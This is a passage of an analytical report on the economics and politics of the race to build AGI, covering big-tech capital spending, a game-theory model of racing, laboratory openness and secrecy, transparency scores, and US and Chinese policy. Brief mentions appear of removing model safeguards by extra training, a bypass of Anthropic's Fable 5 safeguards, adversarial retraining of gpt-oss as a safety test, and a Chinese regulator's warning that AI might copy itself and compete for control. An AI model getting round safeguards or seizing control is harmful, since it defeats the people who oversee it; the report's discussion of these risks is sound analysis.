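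Established technology companies spend far more than the laboratories raise. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which includes data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. The table combines his figures with those for the laboratories.

| Date | What the figure measures | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind | $400 million to over $500 million | Payne; Efrati |
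| July 2019 | Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | GeekWire |
| January 2023 | Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI | $10 billion | GeekWire |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's funding round | $122 billion | Nairametrics |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's next funding round | $15 billion | Interfax-Ukraine |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's public share sale | $81.3 billion | Khaleej Times |
| 2023 | Capital spending of the four companies | About $150 billion | Company reports |
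| 2024 | The same | About $250 billion | Calculated from Fitzgerald |
| 2025 | The same | About $410 billion | Financial Times |
| 2026 | The same, as planned in October | $720 billion to $740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| 2024 | OpenAI's annualised revenue | $3.4 billion | Merchant |
| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | $10 billion | Jin |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion | Jin |

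The laboratories' plans extend much further. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Anthropic has disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, which is roughly a year of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate. The full amount equals about 13 years of sales at that rate, so the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing fast.

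In 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. The four technology companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $10 billion every five days. Most of their equipment serves customers, and some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses, so a single laboratory is a fairer comparison. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, though this too includes the cost of running its models for customers. Even if Sutskever was right about the cost of building AGI, his estimate was a poor guide to the cost of keeping up with competitors.

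### Too little or too much

Executives have often said that they fear spending too little more than spending too much, but they give different reasons. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" because Google could use any excess data centres for something else. That argument applies to any fast-growing business with reusable equipment.

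Mark Zuckerberg's reasoning is closer to a belief in a decisive prize. In September 2025 he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in planning for superintelligence to arrive late and then having it arrive early. Meta would then be out of position for what he considered the most important technology of the age. That November, Altman wrote that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger for OpenAI than having too much.

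Amodei gave more weight to the danger of overspending. In December 2025 he said that a laboratory has to order computing a year or two before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too little, it can't serve its customers, and if it orders too much, it may go bankrupt. He thought some competitors were taking unwise risks. Overbuilding lowers profits for a few years at a company like Google, but a laboratory that depends on investors may not survive it.

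In October 2026 Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said it might have been more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. He supported his plans with a forecast that Amazon's cloud business would grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when they presented their results that month. Executives may avoid the subject because their shareholders care about cash, so the omission is weak evidence of what they believe. But it shows that they thought customer demand was the better argument for that audience.

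### Why a decisive prize can justify a loss

Suppose two companies are each considering an extra data centre that would cost $100 billion and earn $80 billion from customers. Based on sales alone, each data centre would lose $20 billion, so neither company should build one.

Now suppose both companies believe there is a 10 percent chance that one of them will build AGI. The winner would gain $2 trillion and the other nothing. If they have equal computing power, each has a 5 percent chance of winning, which is worth $100 billion on average. If only one builds the extra data centre, its chance rises to 7 percent and its rival's falls to 3 percent. The table gives one company's expected gain in billions of dollars.

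| What happens | Profit from customers | Expected value of the prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company builds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| It builds alone | −20 | 140 | 120 |
| Both companies build | −20 | 100 | 80 |
| Only its rival builds | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains $20 billion by building, whatever the other does, so both build. Because their extra data centres cancel each other out, they end up with $80 billion instead of $100 billion.

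The result depends on the winner taking everything. If the companies expected to share the $2 trillion equally no matter who finished first, each would expect $100 billion without building the data centre, so building it would only lose money. If the winner takes everything, building is worthwhile when the prize is above $1 trillion, because raising the chance of winning $1 trillion by two percentage points is worth $20 billion, the cost of the data centre. Companies that believe in such a prize have this incentive even if the prize isn't real.

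But if customers would pay $110 billion to use each data centre, both companies would build even without the prospect of AGI. So when demand is strong, a company that believes in a decisive prize may behave exactly like one that doesn't.

### Public money and its official purposes

China's largest fund of this kind, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, was set up to reduce the country's dependence on foreign chips. In May 2024 the government and state banks put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into its third phase. A fund for AI itself, of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), followed in January 2025. Two months later the government announced a guidance fund, which uses public money to try to attract other investors. It hoped to raise nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen energy and other fields.

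The four American companies spend the equivalent of China's entire $47 billion chip fund in about three weeks. This comparison understates China's effort because it leaves out spending by local governments and state-owned telephone companies, as well as cheap loans and electricity. Chinese laboratories can also raise private money to build AGI. Semafor reports that Zhipu, a Chinese start-up, planned to spend the proceeds of its share sale on building AGI, and that DeepSeek wanted to at least double the size of every department.

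The main American programme, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, is also for chips. It provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to support factories, with the official aims of securing supplies, creating jobs and protecting national security. The Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, mostly for drones and other vehicles. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of their most advanced models. These contracts are tiny compared with the laboratories' own spending, so they can't be the main source of funding for frontier models.

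None of these programmes was officially intended to build AGI first. Officials may have hoped that chip factories would help with AGI, but a government would also want the chips for cars, phones and missiles. The United States government has less need to fund AGI directly while American companies are spending so much on it.

Gulf states have invested more directly in the laboratories. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into Musk's xAI in February 2026, according to Nairametrics. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, took part in OpenAI's November round. Buying a small share in an American company makes more sense as a financial investment or a way to secure access to the technology than as an attempt to win a race between states, because it doesn't give a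 government control of AGI.

### Demand, cheap capital and the AGI story

#### Cloud demand

The case that ordinary demand drove investment is strong. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48 percent. Hood said Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, in which 73 percent expected to raise their AI budgets and none planned to cut them.

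But some of this demand comes from the laboratories. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, one of its main shareholders. In February 2026 Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and Nvidia promised $30 billion, and both companies sell what OpenAI needs to train its models. If a laboratory pays for computing with money that investors provided because they expect AGI, the cloud company still records an ordinary sale.

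Anthropic's accounts show that this can't be the full explanation. Thousands of businesses were paying the company for models that already existed, whatever they thought about AGI. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times that of a year earlier. Most of the increase came from charges for using its models, and its five largest customers accounted for only about a quarter of total revenue.

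#### Cheap capital

Merchant argues that OpenAI was a product of the 2010s, when low interest rates encouraged investors to support ambitious start-ups that had no clear way to make money. Low rates help explain how OpenAI could attract investors in 2019 without any revenue, but they explain the later boom poorly. The US central bank raised its main interest rate above 5 percent in 2023 and kept it there until September 2024, yet the four companies spent about two-thirds more in 2024 than in 2023.

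Until 2026, they could also pay for data centres out of their own profits. Between January and September of that year, five companies (the four plus Oracle) generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations and spent $556.9 billion on capital equipment, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). They also issued $218 billion of bonds over those nine months, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. They now depend more on investors being willing to lend or go without payouts.

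#### AGI as a fundraising story

In the spring of 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He said he had no idea, and that OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman said he really believed it.

Merchant treats AGI largely as a story that helped OpenAI attract investors, recruits and customers while it had no business plan. He accepts that Altman was probably being honest when he said there was no plan. This explanation still depends on belief, because even if a founder tells the story cynically, it raises money only if some investors believe it or expect to sell their shares to others who do.

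The story worked best on people who invested before there was anything to sell, such as OpenAI's first outside investors in 2019. Microsoft's executives were harder to impress, and by 2022 they wanted revenue. Investors in Anthropic's share sale could study audited sales and costs. In early October 2026 they thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a briefing on its finances, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, which they could do without changing their views of AGI.

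#### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If cheap capital drove the spending, companies should cut back when money becomes harder to raise. The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of this. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting its results, and only 16 percent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey that November wanted companies to increase capital spending. Amazon and Google still told investors they would spend considerably more in 2027. These plans could soon change, since just over half of the fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut within six months.

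The test can't separate customer demand from a race to AGI, because demand was rising too. Telling them apart would require a period when customers' orders fell but rivals kept building. A company only serving demand would then cut its plans, while one racing for a decisive prize would keep building as long as its rivals did. Internal forecasts would be even better evidence if they showed whether a company expected a data centre to make a profit without AGI.

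How companies divide computing power between research and customers could also help show what drove investment. When chips are scarce, a company that uses them to train a new model gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out. Suppose a company could earn $10 billion a year from the chips it reserves for research, and the next model is likely to add only $6 billion a year in profit from ordinary products. The $4 billion difference would roughly measure how much the company is willing to pay for a chance at something larger. Cloud companies and laboratories already know most of these numbers but rarely publish them.

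## Publication and secrecy in companies and states

A laboratory that has spent billions of dollars on a model has an ordinary reason to keep competitors from copying it. Its leaders may also fear that a rival would use their work to reach AGI first, or that criminals would misuse it. OpenAI has given a version of each reason. Because it began by promising to publish, we can compare the reasons it gave at each step with what it withheld.

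### What a laboratory can withhold

A laboratory's research methods include its algorithms, its choice of training data and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. Keeping these methods secret protects the laboratory's lead, because a rival with similar hardware could otherwise use them within months. This protection is imperfect, since employees take what they know to their next job. Secrecy also prevents university researchers from checking the laboratory's claims or building on its results.

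Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove many of its safeguards with a little extra training. Withholding the weights therefore protects the developer's income and the people a misused model could harm. But it hurts customers who want to keep their data on their own computers and outside researchers who want to study how the model works internally.

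Safety findings include the results of tests for dangerous abilities and records of how safeguards failed. Working instructions for bypassing a safeguard could help criminals, so the public benefits if a company fixes the fault before publishing them. Otherwise, secrecy about safety mostly protects the company from embarrassment and regulation. It harms users, governments and other laboratories, which may repeat the company's mistakes.

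A company or government can also hide the existence of a project. This makes sabotage harder and keeps rivals from responding, but it takes away the public's chance to object. Secrecy can backfire if a rival overestimates the project, as the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

### The letter of January 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court file warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. The correspondent linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on 2 January 2016, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

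Sutskever accepted much of the essay's argument. If AI could improve itself very quickly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

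The founders were planning to become less open before OpenAI had a product, a customer or an investor, so commercial interest can't explain the plan. Sutskever worried that the wrong people would build AI first, which is a concern about both misuse and a race. Competition can also favour openness. OpenAI couldn't match the largest salaries at Google and Facebook, but it could attract researchers by letting them publish.

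OpenAI told the public about part of this plan. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that OpenAI might later withhold a dangerous technology. His draft didn't mention recruitment. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", so careful readers had some warning that it might become less open than its name suggested.

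In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety field. She thought many people were right to fear that secrecy would concentrate the power to build AGI.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

#### A staged release

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. At the time, OpenAI withheld the full model because of concerns about "malicious applications". It published a paper about its method and a version of the model 8 percent as large, but not the training code or the full dataset.

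That May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a version about a quarter the size of the full model, then one about half the size in August, while selected universities studied the complete model. OpenAI said evidence of misuse could still change its plan to release the rest. It found no evidence it considered significant and published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

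Withholding the weights had delayed replication only briefly. Two recent graduates of Brown University had trained their own version that summer with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model by August. If a laboratory publishes its method and training is cheap, others can soon produce similar weights. OpenAI admitted in November that other developers had already released larger language models, but it finished its staged release to give later developers a test case.

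The digital rights group EFF objected less to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model than to the way it hinted at dangers without giving evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider misuse before publishing. Concern about misuse explains both the delay and the release of the full model nine months later, after OpenAI had accepted Microsoft's first billion dollars. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, but a wish for publicity or a commercial lead doesn't explain why OpenAI then gave the model away.

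#### A model for rent

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In a May 2020 paper, OpenAI described the method, the model's size and the mixture of its training data, but it has never released the weights. In June it began offering access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back.

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, and the second was that the models were so expensive to run that only large companies could have used the weights. The third was misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes OpenAI as saying that it could cut off harmful users of an API but could never adjust access to a model it had published.

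The safety argument is sound, but the commercial argument also favoured an API, so we can't tell from the API which mattered more. The order in which OpenAI listed its reasons suggests that money came first. If misuse had been its only concern, it could have shared the weights with selected universities, as it had done with GPT-2. Instead, in September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

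#### Silence about the method

OpenAI stopped publishing the method too when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the technical report, it omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It still published a long account of the model's risks and the tests it had run, so it was withholding methods and weights but sharing many safety findings, much as it had predicted in its Charter.

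Sutskever told *The Verge* that week that competition was still a more important reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected safety to become as important. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." But in 2016 he had considered that openness a temporary policy with a practical purpose, so he was changing his mind less than he implied.

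His ranking of competition above safety is good evidence because safety would have been the more flattering answer. But "competition" could mean a race to AGI or an ordinary fight for customers. At the time, ChatGPT was four months old and Google had just announced a rival.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. That month, Altman conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025). In the spring OpenAI promised its first open language model since GPT-2. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the decision to customers who wanted to run models on their own machines or keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

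The two explanations are compatible. Some companies had always wanted to run a model themselves, but now they had a good Chinese one to choose. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told Fortune that value was moving from the models to the applications built on them. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want ChatGPT or the API.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* (Ruiz and Patel) reports that the larger model runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell below the company's own threshold for high risk. OpenAI did not release the training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much better model,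 without publishing the weights.

OpenAI had therefore released its second-best work openly while keeping its best closed. According to OpenAI, its main new models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, were again sold per use by the autumn of 2026. The case for withholding weights had also become stronger than it was for GPT-2. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A laboratory that published the weights of such a model could not take them back.

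### Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories

In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT. Karpathy warned a few months later that OpenAI's open research might help Google for free, but OpenAI gained more from Google's research, since it built its language models on the transformer.

Google DeepMind later became more guarded about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Researchers also said it had become hard to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. An embargo on methods could help Google either in a race to AGI or in selling Gemini, but hiding unfavourable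 comparisons mainly protects a product.

Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that this didn't undercut Meta's revenue, as it would for a closed developer, because Meta's business didn't rely on selling access to models. Meta's mobile apps had been subject to Apple's rules, and he didn't want the company to depend on a competitor's technology again. The Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so Meta's largest competitors couldn't use the models without its approval.

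A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In 2026 Meta launched its first paid API, for its model Muse Spark 1.1, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*. Once Meta sells access to a model, publishing its weights undercuts that revenue.

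The Chinese companies are the hardest to reconcile with the view that racing leads to secrecy. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite, yet Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. DeepSeek also aims to build AGI and has published both weights and detailed descriptions of its methods.

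In a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication *36Kr*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company published its work. He thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage against a disruptive technology, and that even OpenAI's closed approach couldn't stop others from catching up. He believed DeepSeek was protected instead by its team and what the team had learned. He said the company lost little by publishing, and that doing so earned respect and attracted talented people. Sutskever had made the same argument about recruitment eight years earlier.

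Open weights have other advantages for these companies. A foreign business that doesn't trust a Chinese company with its data can run the model itself. A developer short of chips can rely on other people's computers to serve its users. Alibaba can also sell cloud computing to Qwen users, although it has kept some of its largest models closed. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving a model away, and doing so may reduce the leader's profits.

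### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on what they disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index awards one point for each of 100 indicators, which cover the data, compute and other resources behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for six others with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The table covers the six companies that appear in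 all three editions and the two Chinese companies that first appear in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The sharp fall after 2024 is partly due to changes in how transparency was measured. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the rest stricter. The set of companies in the average also changed. It is safer to compare companies within one year, or to look at cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

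The Index also shows that a company can publish a model's weights while disclosing little about the rest of its work. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published the weights of the models examined, yet they averaged about 30 points, compared with about 35 for the closed developers. Companies with closed models can disclose just as little about their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, compute and other resources.

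IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* infers from such differences that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide pressures. But the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and aren't leading contenders to build AGI. The five large American companies in the middle compete much more directly, and their scores are closer together. The pattern is therefore compatible with a race that affects only the companies in it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that business customers demand more information than consumers do.

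Companies do not reliably share safety findings either. Most publish some results, but often without the code and questions outsiders need to repeat the tests. According to Stanford HAI, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. A race is hard to use as a justification for withholding this information, because a rival gains little from learning that a model failed a safety test.

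### How governments guard AI

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports.

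These travel restrictions seem inconsistent with DeepSeek giving its models away. They make more sense if officials think, as Liang implied, that the most valuable secrets are in researchers' heads. A published model doesn't include the failed experiments behind it or the team's plans for the next one. But a government might restrict travel for other reasons, such as to keep foreign companies from hiring its best researchers.

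The United States has relied more on criminal law and security. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files were about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights.

Model weights are an attractive target because a thief who copies one file gets the result of the whole training run. Because that file is large, Anthropic in 2025 limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, so that a thief would need longer to remove them and would be easier to detect. The Biden administration had planned to require licenses to export the most powerful closed weights, but not published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule.

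The American government went further in 2026. After learning of a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, it prohibited foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone because so many of its staff were not American citizens. The immediate concern was that people could misuse the AI to find vulnerabilities in software, but restricting access by nationality makes sense mainly if officials see foreign countries as the threat. The episode also shows how much state secrecy could disrupt a laboratory that recruits from all over the world.

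#### Classified work

The classified work we know about mostly uses commercial models. Anthropic announced a version of Claude for American national security agencies in June 2025, and OpenAI has installed a model on a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Anthropic has also let the National Nuclear Security Administration test in secret whether Claude reveals dangerous nuclear information. None of this amounts to a secret government project to build AGI.

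This doesn't mean that no such project exists. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997, two decades after American academics published the same idea. A large data centre is harder to hide than a few mathematicians because outsiders can observe its construction and electricity demand, but a government could still hide what it was doing inside.

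Secrecy can also reveal that a project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing and left their employers, a rival government could draw a similar conclusion, rightly or wrongly.

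### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* appeared in 2017, when most large AI laboratories still published freely. The paper argues that a laboratory can be open about some things and not others, including its code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and that each choice has different effects.

In the short term, he expected sharing code and science to do mostly good, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. In the long term, openness could discourage investment by making it harder to profit from a discovery. But a company might still publish to attract researchers who want to build a reputation, or to raise demand for something else it sells. He compared such a company to a mining firm that shares a new extraction technique and profits from the ore it already owns.

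His main worry was the final stage before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to build and can only be added once the rest of the system is finished. A leader less than six months ahead would lose its lead by stopping to build it, perhaps to a less careful developer. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

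Openness makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI, and Musk gave this as his reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom was not convinced that many AIs would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same published code might share a flaw. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, but was much less sure about openness in code, science and capabilities.

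#### How his predictions have held up

His account of motives fits the record well. Sutskever and Liang both wanted to use openness to attract recruits, and Alibaba resembles the mining firm when it gives away Qwen and sells the computing power to run it. His worry about identical flaws is also relevant now that developers have built so many models on Qwen.

It is less clear whether openness tightens the race. The best open models moved much closer to the best closed ones during 2024, which fits the view that it does. But OpenAI kept the technical details of GPT-4 secret, and Google and Anthropic still had comparable models within about a year. Employees changed jobs, and competitors could study the product and knew that such a model could be built. Secrecy may have delayed rivals by some months, but we can't know how quickly they would have caught up if OpenAI had published everything.

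Even a short delay could matter near the end of a race. One estimate puts the American lead over China at only two or three months, which would be too short for Bostrom's six-month safety measure. Openness about capabilities is also a problem, because in some formal models rivals take more risks when they learn that they are close. Bostrom was most confident in recommending openness about safety, but that openness remains incomplete in practice.

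### Race, revenue and misuse

Concern about misuse best explains OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. It is also a strong reason to withhold the weights of models that can attack computer systems on their own. It explains less well why OpenAI withheld technical details of GPT-4, because knowing how many parameters a model has is of little use to a criminal who can't afford a training run and much more useful to a well-funded rival.

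In general, commercial interest best explains whether companies publish their model weights. OpenAI withheld its weights when it had a product to sell. Meta published its weights when it wasn't selling access to its models. The French company Mistral, which made its name with open models, offered Mistral Medium 3 only through an API. These choices follow from how each company makes money and don't depend on a belief in AGI.

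Belief in a race influenced openness most clearly before OpenAI had any revenue to protect. Its founders agreed in 2016 to become less open as AI got closer, because they feared who else might build it. Sutskever's later company, Safe Superintelligence, set out with superintelligence as its only product and has published almost no research. It has no customers, so they can't be the reason for its secrecy, although its investors may hope for some eventually.

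Competition in the race and protection of revenue are much harder to separate as motives for keeping methods secret. In a 2023 pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A laboratory that believed this would have good reason to guard its methods for even a year, but so would a company that only wanted to keep its customers for that year.

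Open Chinese models show that a company can pursue AGI without keeping its weights secret. If a company's openness depends on its position in the race, it should begin to withhold its best models and methods once it takes the lead. That explanation would be wrong if Alibaba or DeepSeek overtook the American laboratories and went on publishing everything.

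## Government documents and whether states are racing

Companies in both the United States and China say they want to build AGI, but there is a state race only if their governments want it too. Policy documents are the best public evidence of what governments want, because ministries, local officials and state banks act on the goals in them. For each document, we can ask whether it names AGI, provides money for it and sets a goal of being first. A government may instead want to spread AI through its economy or depend less on foreign suppliers.

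### China's plans since 2017

China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). It called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in it.

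China announced that it wanted to lead, but its targets were for an industry, and its research topics included chips, robots and driverless vehicles. According to an essay by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, reproduced by Personal Learnings, AGI appears only once, as a subject for mathematical research.

The later "AI Plus" policy is mainly about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and that AGI is not their goal.

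Chinese leaders have sometimes used the term AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese phrase for AGI. But Chan notes in an essay that the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot that handles many tasks. When Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo about AI in April 2025, he called it a strategic technology and didn't mention AGI.

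Chinese officials are familiar with the idea that AI might far surpass people. In its 2025 safety framework, China's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control (Mint, 2026). The regulator was describing something close to superintelligence, which it treated as a danger to prevent and not as a goal. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. He also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a reference to American restrictions on selling chips to China.

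### American plans and chip controls

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race* (2024) that the Commission had given little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

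Unlike the Commission, the White House can spend money and set policy. In July 2025 it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan declared that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposed to speed up permits for data centres, remove regulations, encourage open-weight models and help American companies sell complete AI systems to allies. The administration was openly racing for market share and influence over standards, rather than to build AGI first.

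A November 2025 executive order borrowed the Commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project and created the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' computers and data to build AI for scientific research. The mission is a large public AI project, but its official purpose is to speed up science.

American chip controls are stronger evidence of racing because they are meant to slow a rival. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how they grew from restrictions on individual companies into the broad rules of October 2022, which the government tightened in 2023 and 2024. The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, with the power of its best chip but slower connections. DeepSeek used H800s for its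 V3 and R1 models. In 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed, so slower connections no longer made a powerful chip legal to export.

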